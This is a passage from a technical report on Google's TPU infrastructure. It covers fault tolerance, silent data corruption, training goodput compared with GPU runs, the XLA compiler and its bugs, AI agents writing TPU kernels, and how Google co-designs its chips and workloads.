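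The detours slow training somewhat. In Google's tests with one switch down, all-to-all exchanges ran at 92% to 102% of their normal throughput. All-reduces slowed more, because traffic between neighbouring chips lost half its throughput. Across nine Google workloads, training steps took 0.5% to 8.6% longer, and 2.6% longer for the one large language model among them. Users accept this slowdown for 95% of jobs, and fewer than 2% of jobs use detours at any one time.

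Google reports 99.98% availability for its TPU v4 pods with fault-tolerant routing. This figure measures whether users can reach working cubes, so a job can still lose time when it crashes and restarts on other cubes. About 1% of training jobs ran into hardware outages. Most TPU v4 jobs are small, with nearly three-quarters of slices in a 2022 sample having fewer than 512 chips, so the rate must be much higher for the largest runs.

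### Chips that give wrong answers

Some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In training it spreads quickly, because an all-reduce adds one chip's bad gradient to the total that every other chip uses. The corruption may come from a manufacturing defect or from ageing. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults in GPUs, notes that the heavy load of training can bring out defects that factory stress tests miss.

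For its first Gemini models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat every step the error might have touched. For Gemini 2.5, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. The software is deterministic, so the same inputs should always give the same results, and a mismatch identifies the faulty chip within a few minutes. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini team's technical report, reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of those turned out to involve real hardware corruption, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps.

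Ironwood adds two defences in the chip itself, described by Jouppi and colleagues in 2026:

- A built-in self-test runs known calculations through the matrix units. Google uses it in the factory, when it installs the chips, and later to find chips that have developed faults in service.
- A replay unit checks the vector unit, which handles most arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. Each TPU instruction has slots for several operations, and the compiler cannot always fill them all. The replay unit picks operations at random and uses empty slots to run them again on different circuits. If the two results differ, one of the circuits is probably faulty.

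The replays don't slow the program because they use slots that would otherwise stay empty. Google says the replays have found defective chips that every other test had missed, but gives no count. They check only a sample of vector operations, and the self-test uses prepared calculations, so neither directly checks the matrix results of a live training step.

Meta uses the same principle in software. It runs identical training steps on a single server several times and looks for differences in the results. Finding a fault can still be slow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta traced 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers, and that the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than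 10 million. Google's figure of a few minutes suggests a real lead, and most of that lead came from software that predates Ironwood.

### What Google's goodput figures count

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, defines a training run's goodput as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the total time of the job. Liu and colleagues' curves instead measure goodput as a share of chips. The Gemini report gives a goodput of 97% for the largest Gemini 1.0 run, up from 85% for Google's earlier large models.

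Google kept some cubes in each TPU v4 pod as standbys for the Gemini 1.0 run, but it credits the improvement to keeping extra copies of the model's state in the machines' memory, so a failed part of the run could recover from an intact copy. With the usual method, the run saves a checkpoint to storage at intervals, and every chip has to load it after a failure.

Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Each time, the run dropped the slice with the failure and continued on the rest. Dropping a slice took tens of seconds, and the run kept about 97% of its normal speed until the slice returned. Waiting for the scheduler to find healthy machines would have taken ten minutes or more per failure.

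Google reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, including repeated work. About half the remaining time went to these changes, and the other half to rare cases in which they failed. About 4.5% of the steps were replays, or steps that engineers repeated after returning to an earlier point to fix a problem with the model. Excluding repeated work, as the Gemini 1.0 figure does, would lower the 93.4% to about 89%. The 2025 run was also larger and more spread out than the Gemini 1.0 run, so comparing their figures doesn't show that Google's methods got worse.

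For TPU 8t, Vahdat gives a target of over 97% goodput, which he defines as useful, productive compute time. Google plans to reach it partly by steering traffic around faulty ICI links without stopping the job. TPU v4 could not do this because it fixed its routes when a job started. Google has not yet published a goodput result from a real TPU 8t run.

### How GPU runs compare

Similar figures have been published for large GPU runs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives those for Meta's Llama 3 and for ByteRobust, a recovery system from the Chinese company ByteDance. Salpekar and colleagues give the later Meta figures.

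| Run | Chips | Effective time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Meta | 16,384 GPUs | over 90% | measured over 54 days |
| ByteRobust, ByteDance | 9,600 GPUs | 97% | measured over three months |
| Recurring job, Meta | about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | measured |
| Standard recovery, Meta | about 100,000 GPUs | 44% | calculated |
| New recovery method, Meta | about 100,000 GPUs | 80% | calculated from a test on 98,000 GPUs |
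| Gemini 1.0, Google | several TPU v4 pods | 97% | measured |
| Gemini 2.5, Google | several 8,960-chip TPU v5p pods | 93.4% | measured, including repeated steps |

Companies define effective time in different ways, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The table shows no advantage for Google in runs of up to about 32,000 GPUs.

TPUs also don't seem to break much less often than GPUs. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 0.2 hardware interruptions a day per 1,000 GPUs. TPU v4 machines, which have four chips each, fail at about the same rate per 1,000 chips. The comparison is rough because Google counts failed machines, Meta counts interrupted jobs, and the chips come from different generations. Meta has also improved since Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or 3.8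 a day per 1,000 servers if each server had eight GPUs.

The case for Google is stronger at larger scales. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, which can leave as little as eight minutes in every 18 for training. Standby GPUs shorten the search for replacements, but reconnecting 98,000 GPUs takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. The first training step after a restart can take several more minutes.

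Meta's new method is close to what Google did for Gemini 2.5. It divides the job into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with a full copy of the model, and restarts only the group with the failure. Meta had to write its own all-reduce because Nvidia's standard library requires a fixed set of GPUs. The method cuts the pause to three minutes. Meta found no significant loss of model quality, but it tested on 256 GPUs and extrapolated to the full size.

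Google's run also failed several times an hour, but it lost about four minutes of each hour, compared with about 12 in Meta's estimate. This difference is the best evidence in these figures for a Google advantage. Google says its changes were fairly simple because a single Pathways program controls every chip in the run, so the advantage seems to come more from the runtime software than from the optical switches.

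More recent GPU reports show steady progress, though none gives a comparable figure for effective time:

- *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes Meta's move to AMD's MI350X GPUs. The training-failure rate more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed memory faults and silent corruption, and it is approaching the rate on Meta's Nvidia GPUs.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 99 failures in one large reinforcement-learning deployment on Nvidia GPUs, of which software resolved 89 without human help. Failed network cards were harder to find at first because a bug in Nvidia's communication library hid the error, so jobs simply hung.
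- *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, even links that last five years on average would produce a first failure in under half an hour. It also warns about parts that slow down without failing. Slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

### Spare chips in every rack

A company without optical switches could keep spare chips in each rack. Google's engineers argue against this in the 2026 review because the spare TPUs, and the separate switch chips needed to connect them, could take up nearly half of each rack and make the system more expensive. Google would also have to choose the number of spares before knowing how often parts fail. Programmers would have to deal with a fast network inside the rack and a slower one outside it, whereas an Ironwood pod has one network for all 9,216 chips.

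Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, plus nine trays of switches that connect every GPU to every other, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). If a company kept two GPU trays in each rack as spares, 11 of the 27 trays would hold switches or spares, which supports Google's estimate of the space needed. With 128 such racks, the company would have 9,216 GPUs, of which 8,192 would be working and 1,024 spare, the same numbers as in an Ironwood pod running four 2,048-chip jobs.

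The rack spares would cope better with unreliable hosts, because a single fault removes four GPUs from Nvidia's rack but 64 TPUs from a large job. If each GPU tray works 99% of the time, all 128 racks have enough working trays about 91% of the time. With equally reliable hosts, an Ironwood pod would average only 123 healthy cubes, fewer than the 128 it needs. At 99.9%, both designs almost always have enough. This calculation leaves out power, cooling and switch failures, which can stop a whole rack, but it suggests that Google's case against rack spares rests more on cost and simpler programming than on availability.

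## What does the TPU compiler do, and why is it hard to rebuild?

Besides doing the work of caches, XLA decides which operations a TPU runs at the same time. Most processors make that decision in their circuits while a program runs. XLA plans both before the program starts, so the quality of its plan limits how fast the TPU runs.

A training TPU has two large cores, called TensorCores, while at least one rival accelerator has 1,472 small ones. Jouppi and colleagues argue that two large cores are easier to program than many small ones.

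Each instruction is a very long instruction word, which bundles several operations. One unit of the core reads the bundle and sends each operation to the unit that performs it. The compiler works out which operations can safely run together. Bundles were 322 bits long on TPU v2 and are more than 50% longer on Ironwood. Google can change the format with each generation because it recompiles programs for the new chip, whereas makers of ordinary processors have to keep old programs running.

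Each core also has a small, fast scratchpad memory, which holds 64 MB on Ironwood, compared with the core's 96 GB of HBM. Data reaches the scratchpad only if the program contains an instruction to copy it there. The copies run in the background, so a well-planned program fetches the next block of data while the core works on the current one, a technique called double buffering. Starting a copy too late leaves the core waiting, and starting it too early takes up space that other data needs.

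### How a systolic array multiplies

Most of a TPU's arithmetic takes place in square grids of multipliers called systolic arrays. Suppose a 2×2 array holds the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and the input is the pair (5, 6). The correct output is (5×1 + 6×3, 5×2 + 6×4), or (23, 34). The array computes it in three ticks of its clock:

1. The 5 enters the top row from the left. The first cell multiplies it by 1 and passes the result, 5, down.
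2. The 5 moves right to the next cell, which multiplies it by 2 and passes 10 down. Meanwhile the 6 enters the bottom row, where the first cell multiplies it by 3, adds the 5 from above and outputs 23.
3. The 6 moves right, and the last cell multiplies it by 4, adds the 10 from above and outputs 34.

The next input pair follows one tick behind the first, so once the array is full, every cell works on every tick. The chip reads each input number from memory once and uses it across a whole row of cells, and it never writes the partial sums back to memory. Google used 128×128 arrays through TPU v5p. It moved to 256×256 with TPU v6e, a chip aimed mainly at inference, and kept that size for Ironwood. A 256×256 array does 65,536 multiplications per tick.

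A TPU handles arithmetic other than matrix multiplication on a separate vector unit, which is far slower than its matrix unit. *Systolic Linear Attention* (Amirkhanyan and Cheng, 2026) puts Ironwood's matrix throughput at about 128 times its vector throughput, compared with about 15 times on Nvidia's H100. A model that needs a lot of non-matrix arithmetic therefore loses more speed on a TPU than on an H100.

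### One layer, from Python to machine code

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets each token use information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward step is simpler and enough to show what the compiler does. Suppose a chip group handles 32,768 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers. The step multiplies these numbers by a 4,096×16,384 matrix of weights, applies a simple function to every number in the result, and then multiplies by a 16,384×4,096 matrix to return to 4,096 numbers per token.

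A researcher writes a function in a few lines of Python. JAX runs the function once with placeholders that have a shape but no values, and records the operations. XLA receives the record as a graph in a format called HLO (High-Level Optimizer), which lists the operations and the shapes of the matrices.

XLA then divides the work among chips, a step engineers call sharding. Suppose the researcher marks only the first weight matrix, asking for its 16,384 columns to be split among four chips. Each chip will then compute a quarter of the columns of the result. The simple function treats each number separately, so its output is split the same way. XLA has to split the second matrix by rows to match. Each chip's output is then full size but includes only a quarter of the terms in every sum, so XLA adds an all-reduce to add the four outputs together.

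The researcher annotates a few arrays and the compiler completes the plan, a method Google described in *GSPMD* (2021). *GShard* (2020) explains that compiling for thousands of chips takes about as long as compiling for a few, because every chip runs the same program on its own share of the data. Shardy, the open-source successor to GSPMD, also draws on a second Google system, described in *PartIR* (2024).

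The next job is fusion. In this example, each chip's share of the first result is 256 MB, twice what an Ironwood chip's two scratchpads can hold. A simple program would write the result to HBM and read it back to apply the function. At Ironwood's full memory speed, that round trip takes about 0.07 milliseconds, compared with 0.48 milliseconds for the multiplication at full speed. XLA avoids the round trip by cutting the result into tiles of, say, 1,024 tokens, or 8 MB. It computes one tile, applies the function while the tile is still in the scratchpad, and then writes it to HBM once. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on testing the compiler, calls fusion the cornerstone of XLA on TPUs.

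Tile size strongly affects performance because large tiles need fewer transfers but leave less room to fetch the next one. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes an attention kernel that used tiles of about 16,000 tokens, which left almost no space for fetching ahead. Cutting the tiles to about 4,000 tokens made a small model generate text 49% faster.

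Google finds good compiler settings by search. *TpuGraphs* (2023) reports that Google tuned the tile sizes of its most heavily used kernels every day, which saved about 2% of all its TPU time. Google also tuned choices that span the whole graph, such as which operations to fuse, and this made some large production models 10–20% faster. The paper on Google's current tuner, *CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has forty authors.

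XLA also tries to overlap communication with computation so that chips spend less time waiting. In the feed-forward example, it can cut the second multiplication and the all-reduce into pieces, so that the chips add up the first piece of the output while they compute the second piece. Otherwise, they would finish the whole multiplication and then wait for the all-reduce. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) reports that this overlap raised throughput by up to 1.38 times. A language model with 500 billion weights reached 72% of peak speed on 1,024 TPUs.

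Finally, XLA translates each fused kernel into a lower-level form called LLO (Low-Level Optimizer), which specifies the loops over tiles, the copies into and out of the scratchpad, and the work of each unit. XLA then packs these operations into instruction bundles. Real programs are much larger than this example. Cano and his co-authors sampled about 200,000 production graphs and found that more than 40% had over 10,000 operations, even with each fused kernel counted as one.

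### Models that don't fill the array

A systolic array reaches full speed only when the matrices fill it. In the 2×2 example, an input of one number instead of two would leave the bottom row multiplying zeros. On larger arrays, XLA adds zeros to any side of a matrix that is too short, which wastes multiplications in the same way.

Attention often runs into this problem. It divides the work among many heads, each of which compares tokens using its own short list of numbers. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, each head uses 128 numbers per token. On a 256 × 256 array, there are enough tokens to fill every column, but the 128 numbers fill only half the rows, so only 256 × 128 = 32,768 of the 65,536 multipliers do useful work. Attention then needs a second multiplication, in which the 128 numbers fill only half the columns, so again at most half the multipliers do useful work.

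OpenAI's gpt-oss has attention heads of 64 numbers, which can use at most 25% of the array. DeepSeek's attention compares tokens using 192 numbers, so it can use at most 75%. These limits apply only to the attention multiplications, since the large feed-forward matrices easily fill the array. Llama's heads didn't have this problem on older TPUs because they fit a 128-wide array exactly.

GPUs multiply matrices in much smaller blocks. A developer who designs a model for GPUs can choose heads of size 64 with almost no loss of speed and may never notice that the model is a poor fit for TPUs.

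Amirkhanyan and Cheng, who work at Google, tested how much of such a mismatch better code can fix. They started with Kimi Delta Attention, a method developed on GPUs that replaces the growing record of past tokens with a fixed-size summary. It fits Ironwood badly for three reasons:

- Its heads of 128 numbers leave half of the array's rows empty.
- Each of the 128 numbers fades from the summary at its own rate, which creates a lot of work for the slow vector unit.
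- Every head solves its own system of equations for each block of text.

Fusing the whole layer into one kernel made it only 3% faster. A redesign of the layer then widened the heads to 256 numbers, gave each group of 64 numbers a common rate of fading, and let up to four heads share one system of equations. In tests on up to 2,048 Ironwood chips, models with the new layer trained 11–24% faster than with one open-source TPU version of the original and 4–21% faster than with a better one. Prediction quality stayed within 3%.

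That result favours companies that design their own models, since a company running somebody else's finished model has to accept its shape. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that tuning takes weeks for a model that fits the array, while a model that doesn't fit needs new kernels just to match GPUs.

### Pallas, for what XLA writes badly

XLA plans best when the shape of every array is fixed in advance. Where XLA does badly, engineers can write the kernel themselves in Pallas, which lets them specify individual copies between memories and control what the core computes on each block. A second compiler, Mosaic, translates the kernel, which then rejoins the usual compilation path at LLO.

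*Ragged Paged Attention* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pallas kernel for serving many users at once, when requests differ in length and the mix changes constantly. The kernel adds new entries to the store of past tokens while it computes attention, so the core doesn't wait for the update. On Llama 3 8B, it reaches 86% of Ironwood's memory bandwidth while generating text and 73% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate while reading prompts.

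Even in Pallas, engineers can't control everything. XLA determines how arrays are laid out in memory and may pad a 12×128 array to 16×128. Jiang and colleagues couldn't tell XLA to use smaller memory tiles, so they added an extra dimension to their arrays, which forced it to. Engineers need to know how the compiler behaves well enough to find workarounds like this.

Hand-written kernels help most where memory is the bottleneck. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong et al., 2026) compared eight expert Pallas kernels with XLA's own code on TPU v6e. The expert kernels were 2.08 times as fast by geometric mean, 3.5 times as fast for a common type of attention, and 16.3 times as fast for attention over requests of different lengths. They were no faster at plain multiplication of large matrices, where XLA already used about 79% of the array. A rival's compiler could therefore do well on most of the arithmetic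 in training and still need expert kernels for attention.

### Pathways, for the whole job

The runtime launches the compiled program, supplies data and saves checkpoints. Usually, each host computer runs its own copy of the program, and the copies must stay synchronized. Pathways instead uses a single program for the whole job and sends each host its share of the work, which helped the Gemini 2.5 run drop failed slices and continue.

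Wongpanich and colleagues report that use of Pathways inside Google rose quickly over one year, and that jobs using it tended to lose less time to loading, waiting and repeated work. They suggest that control by a single program may be the reason. The size of the benefit is unclear because they don't give absolute figures, for proprietary reasons, and because jobs that moved to Pathways may differ from other jobs in other ways.

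The same team describes a simpler way to save TPU time, which is to compile programs in advance on cheaper general-purpose processors and reuse the results.

### What carries over between generations

The block diagram of TPU v2 still describes every training TPU through Ironwood. Google has mostly added more and larger copies of the same parts. Its workload has changed far more than the hardware. In 2016, simple networks called multilayer perceptrons made up 61% of Google's use of neural networks, while in 2026 transformers make up 74% of its training workload.

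Because the design is stable, engineers can reuse their work when a new chip arrives. The kernel described by Jiang and colleagues runs on every generation from v4 to v7 with only its block sizes changed. Customers' model code carries over too, even to TPU 8i, which has new wiring. A company that redesigns its cores every two years would have to redo much of this work each time.

The stability has limits. Doubling the width of the array made heads of 128 numbers inefficient. On TPU v4 and v5p, the compiler presented a chip's two cores as one large core, but JAX shows Ironwood's two cores as separate devices. TPU 8i replaces the small cores for irregular memory access with a new unit for collective operations. Wongpanich and colleagues write that programs on a new TPU may at first run well below the chip's peak speed because engineers haven't yet adapted the compiler and models to it.

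### What is open and what is not

Anyone can read most of the upper layers of Google's software. In *Operator Fusion in XLA* (2023), outside researchers studied XLA's source code to learn how it chooses which operations to fuse. They found that it follows fixed rules written by experienced developers, and that some of these rules are so cautious that they miss useful optimisations.

Google has long distributed the back end, the part of the compiler that turns a fused kernel into TPU instructions, as a compiled library called libtpu rather than as source code.

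| Part | Can outsiders read it? | Use to a company with its own chip |
|---|---|---|
| JAX, sharding tools and XLA's general optimisations | Yes | Can adopt them directly |
| Published Pallas kernels | Yes | Can copy the ideas but must rewrite the code |
| TPU back end | No | None, since it needs a back end for its own chip |
| Tuning results and production programs | Mostly no | Must collect its own |

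Keeping the back end secret gives Google limited protection, because a rival with a different chip couldn't use the code anyway. The open layers save the rival years of work on sharding and general optimisation, but it still has to write its own back end, tune it and find the bugs.

Some of that work can be automated. *Automatically Generating ML Compiler Backends from Tensor Accelerator ISA Descriptions* (2025) presents a method for generating a back end from a description of a chip's instructions. The method uses XLA for the rest of the compiler, including the steps that decide what to fuse and how large to make the tiles. Google retunes those choices every day for its own chips, so a generated back end would be a working starting point but wouldn't match XLA on TPUs.

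### How long it takes to trust a compiler

A compiler can also produce code that runs normally but gives wrong results. In training, such an error can ruin weeks of work without warning. In 2025, an XLA bug of this kind degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models.

XLA's test suite contains more than 40,000 test definitions. Engineers run them with different shapes, number formats and chips, so one pass takes well over a million runs. Even so, Cano and colleagues describe a testing campaign that led to fixes for more than 142 previously undiscovered bugs, with 103 more under review. Of the fixed bugs, 43% were in the lowest layer, which generates code for the main cores, and another 25% were in the steps that simplify the graph, though these shares partly reflect where the team looked.

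One bug came from an attempt to save a few bytes. Some fused kernels visit the same output tile several times and must add to it on every visit after the first. The compiler left out the small record of visited tiles when its analysis classified the record as unnecessary. In one case the analysis was wrong, and the kernel overwrote its partial sums instead of adding to them. A customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100. Google's tests had flagged the bug a few days earlier, but the engineers hadn't yet shipped a fix.

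Another bug disappeared whenever engineers tried to look at it. A program rounded numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the rounded values from the originals to measure the rounding error. Inside a fused kernel, the compiler kept every value in 32 bits and skipped the rounding, so the measured error was always zero. Splitting the kernel to inspect it forced the values through 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding and hid the bug. The engineers found it with a tool that pauses the chip inside the intact kernel and reads its registers.

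The most useful tests came from the production tuner, which tries unusual tile sizes in search of speed and now also checks that each version gives the same answer as the default. These tests take Google little extra work because it already tunes real programs every day. A new chip maker can write artificial tests, but it has far fewer real programs to check, and Cano and colleagues found that neither artificial tests nor tests on real programs were enough alone.

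### Whether AI agents close the gap

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is making kernel writing, at least, much easier. AI models initially knew little about TPUs because Pallas is far rarer in their training data than CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPUs. Tschand and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash 50 TPU kernels to speed up, and only 5.8% of its attempts were correct. When they added a carefully chosen set of public documentation, 37.3% were correct, and the model solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once. Kernels from the best method ran 1.36 times as fast as XLA's code on average. On the eight tasks that also had expert-written kernels, the model's kernels ran 1.60 times as fast as XLA's code, and the experts' ran 2.08 times as fast.

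Two months later, Google's *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did better on the same 50 tasks by using Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop that plans a kernel, writes it, tests it, measures its speed and tries again. With five runs per task, it solved all 50 and averaged 1.62 times XLA's speed. A hundred attempts without the loop solved only ten tasks. The team kept hand-written kernels out of the reference material so the agents couldn't copy them.

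On the eight tasks with expert kernels, the agents averaged 2.69 times XLA's speed and the experts 2.43, according to the results table. The paper's introduction gives 2.32 and 2.02. The agents' lead depends on one kernel, where they were nearly three times as fast as the expert. Without it, the table's averages become 2.36 for the agents and 2.43 for the experts. On attention over requests of different lengths, the agents reached only 1.42 times XLA's speed, against the expert's 4.65. Tschand and colleagues measured the experts' largest gain, 16.3 times, also on this kind of attention, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

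Agents can also learn to program a chip that few people have programmed. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, Chun (2026) used a group of agents to write kernels for an accelerator from FuriosaAI, whose programming language is new and has little documentation. The agents summarised the manual, ran small experiments to measure the chip and recorded the rules that its compiler enforced. In 12 days they produced three kernels for generating text that ran 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Each took at most 1.25 times as long as moving the model's weights alone, so little room for improvement remained. However, the result covers only these three kernels, and the agents relied on FuriosaAI's existing compiler. The slow official versions also suggest how far behind a smaller chip maker's software can be.

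The same tools help Google. Cano and colleagues used groups of agents to read XLA's source code, write tests aimed at its weak points, and draft fixes. The agents found and fixed a bug that made a program writing to position 5 of an array also overwrite position 261, because the compiler numbered positions with an 8-bit counter that starts again after 256 values. Other agents reviewed each fix, and a human maintainer had to approve it before it went into the compiler.

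The agents rarely made small mistakes in code with clear specifications. They mostly failed when a change depended on an unwritten rule about the hardware or another part of the compiler. Google's maintainers have had nearly a decade with the same basic core design to learn those rules. A company with a new chip has to discover its own rules before it can write them down for an agent.

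## What does Google gain by being its own main user?

By 2022, more than 90% of the training at Google ran on TPUs. By 2023, Google had built dozens of TPU v4 pods, and only eight of them served outside customers, according to that year's TPU v4 paper by Jouppi and colleagues. Google therefore designed the chips and decided most of what ran on them, so its engineers could adapt the chips and the workloads to each other, a practice called co-design.

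### Designing for models that don't exist yet

Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space that a chip might take two years to go from the start of design to a data centre, and then has to stay useful for three to five more. Its designers therefore have to predict what researchers will want to compute two to six years ahead.

Google's model researchers tell the chip architects which ideas they expect to work by the time a new chip is ready. Large changes usually go into the generation after next, because the design of the next one is already too far along. Google runs extensive experiments before making a large change to check that the idea works. It sometimes also adds a small, unproven feature, risking a tiny part of the chip for the chance to make some operation run ten times as fast.

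Researchers also design new models to suit chips that Google has already committed to. They may train a model in a low-precision number format that only a later chip generation will fully support.

*Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that TPU architects use when they test proposed chips in simulation. Each design cycle produces hundreds of gigabytes of results on chips, networks and models that don't exist yet. When Google updates its specifications and model assumptions each quarter, a proposed chip's expected lead over its predecessor can shift by tens of percent. The architects then have to work out whether the chip, the models or the way of dividing the models caused the shift. A wrong answer is expensive because Google commits billions of dollars to a generation years before it enters service.

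A chip maker with no models of its own can run similar simulations, but it has to guess what future models will look like or get that information from customers.

### Decisions in the eighth generation

Vahdat lists several features of the 2026 chips that came from the needs of particular models. One is TPU 8i's on-chip memory, which Google sized for the KV cache of reasoning models. The KV cache is a record of all the earlier tokens in a conversation, and the model rereads it for each new token it writes. Reading it from HBM leaves the cores idle.

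If a model stores 64 KB per token, Ironwood's 128 MB scratchpad could hold the data for about 2,000 tokens and TPU 8i's 384 MB could hold about 6,000, assuming nothing else took up the space. Tripling this memory was a large step, since Google had only quadrupled it between TPU v2 and Ironwood. That growth was slow because on-chip memory cells have shrunk more slowly than the circuits that do arithmetic.

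The extra memory doesn't help every model. In Kushnir and colleagues' simulations, the larger scratchpad helped mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts when the system had to respond in under two seconds. The chip could keep the experts' weights in the scratchpad or fetch them ahead of time, which avoided waiting for HBM. With more experts or a looser time limit, the benefit disappeared. Vahdat's explanation concerns the KV cache rather than experts' weights, but both may be right, since the same memory can hold either. The simulations show why it helps to know which models a chip will serve, though not how Google settled on 384 MB.

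Google hasn't published the calculation behind Virgo's bandwidth target, but a rough estimate shows how it could have arrived at one. Suppose a training step takes one second and the designers allow 1% of it, or 10 milliseconds, for exchanging gradients between pods. For a model with a trillion weights, each chip would need about 40 GB/s to exchange its share of about 0.4 GB, which is slightly less than Virgo appears to provide.

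### SparseCore, from advertisements to all-reduces

Google designed the SparseCore, a small core that handles irregular memory access, for recommendation models. These models choose advertisements, rank search results and suggest videos and apps. Most of their inputs are categories, such as the words in a search query. The model looks up each category in a table and gets a list of numbers called an embedding. A table for 80,000 words might have a row of 100 numbers for each word.

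The tables in one model can total several terabytes, so Google spreads them across many chips. Each training example needs a few short rows from scattered places. The TPU's main cores handle these lookups poorly because they work best on large, regular blocks of numbers. The host computers also handle them poorly, because four TPUs share one host and its much slower memory.

SparseCores fetch many short pieces of data at once and exchange them over ICI, but use only about 5% of the chip's area and power. On TPU v4, one of Google's production recommendation models ran five to seven times slower when engineers put its tables in the hosts' memory instead.

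Google needed this hardware for its own business and didn't have to persuade any customer to pay for it. Other companies with the same need found other solutions. Meta, for example, built a system of 128 GPUs that could train embedding tables with up to 12 trillion weights.

As transformers took over Google's workload, engineers found other uses for the SparseCores. A SparseCore can handle collective operations, which involve fetching data, combining it with data from other chips and sending it on, while the main cores continue with matrix arithmetic. Google also uses SparseCores to find the largest values in a list and to run some of the small, irregular operations in text generation.

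Of the two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t keeps the SparseCores for both embeddings and collective operations. TPU 8i replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores with a dedicated unit, which Gupta and Mugazambi write cuts the on-chip delay of collective operations by a factor of five.

### Workloads change faster than chips

Google's published figures show how quickly its mix of neural networks changed. The table gives each type's share of TPU use. The figures up to 2022 come from Jouppi and colleagues' 2023 paper, and the last row comes from their 2026 review. Recurrent networks read text one word at a time, and convolutional networks mostly process images.

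| Date | Work measured | Recommendation and similar | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | inference | 61% | 29% | 5% | – |
| April 2019 | training and inference | 27% | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| February 2020 | inference | 25% | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| October 2022 | training | 24% | 2% | 12% | 57% |
| 2026 | training | not given | under 0.5% | not given | 74% |

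The main trend is clear, though the rows aren't fully comparable because some cover inference and others training. Recurrent networks nearly disappeared, and recommendation models fell from 61% to about a quarter. In 2026, the remaining 26% covered both recommendation models and every other kind of network.

Google takes two to three years to design, make and install a chip. Its engineers kept the design of TPU v4 general. If they had devoted much of it to speeding up recurrent networks, most of that effort would have been wasted by 2022. They began work on the chip two years before OpenAI published GPT-3, and they credit its flexibility and balance for how well it later suited large language models.

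Having the researchers in-house did not remove the risk of building hardware poorly suited to new models. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, but TPU v3, released in 2018, still had fixed two-dimensional wiring that made large language models hard to divide efficiently across chips.

Individual models change even faster. One recommendation model went through 43 versions between 2017 and 2022, about one every six weeks, and ran on all five TPU products of that period. At that rate, it would go through 17 to 26 versions while Google developed one chip. Much of the adjustment therefore has to happen in the compiler.

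Google took on another risk when it split the eighth generation into separate training and inference chips, because it could misjudge how much of each it would need. 张's *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, an October 2026 account of an interview Vahdat gave to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that Google let each chip run the other's work at reduced performance. Without that option, Google would have had to predict demand for training and for inference over the chips' six-year life.

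Google could also make a much more specialised chip, and is reportedly developing one optimised for its own Gemini models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026). A sudden change in Gemini's design could leave Google with chips of little use, but a company that controls both the model and the chip could take that risk more easily than one selling to many model developers.

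### Measuring the whole fleet

Once its chips are running, Google needs to know how much of their capacity goes into useful work. The usual measure is occupancy, the share of chips assigned to jobs. A chip can be occupied while it waits for data or runs a badly compiled program. Wongpanich and colleagues describe Google's alternative, ML Productivity Goodput, which multiplies three shares:

- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's capacity during which jobs have all the chips they need at the same time.
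- Runtime goodput is the share of that time spent on progress that the job saves. Loading, waiting and any work lost in a crash don't count.
- Program goodput compares the ideal running time with the actual running time. Google estimates the ideal from the arithmetic in the model before the compiler changes anything, so the compiler's choices cannot change the target.

Take a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 chip-hours of capacity. Its jobs have complete sets of chips for 950 of those hours, a scheduling goodput of 0.95. They make saved progress during 855 hours, a runtime goodput of 0.90. Their programs run at half the ideal speed, a program goodput of 0.50. The overall figure is

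0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 0.43,

so the fleet did about 430 hours' worth of ideal work, although its occupancy was at least 95%. Perfect scheduling would raise the total only to 0.45, while raising program goodput from 0.50 to 0.60 would raise it to 0.51.

The three shares also affect one another. If a chip spends much of its time waiting for the host to prepare data, a faster program only makes it wait longer. Program goodput rises, runtime goodput falls and the total stays the same. An engineer who measured only program goodput would mistake this for an improvement.

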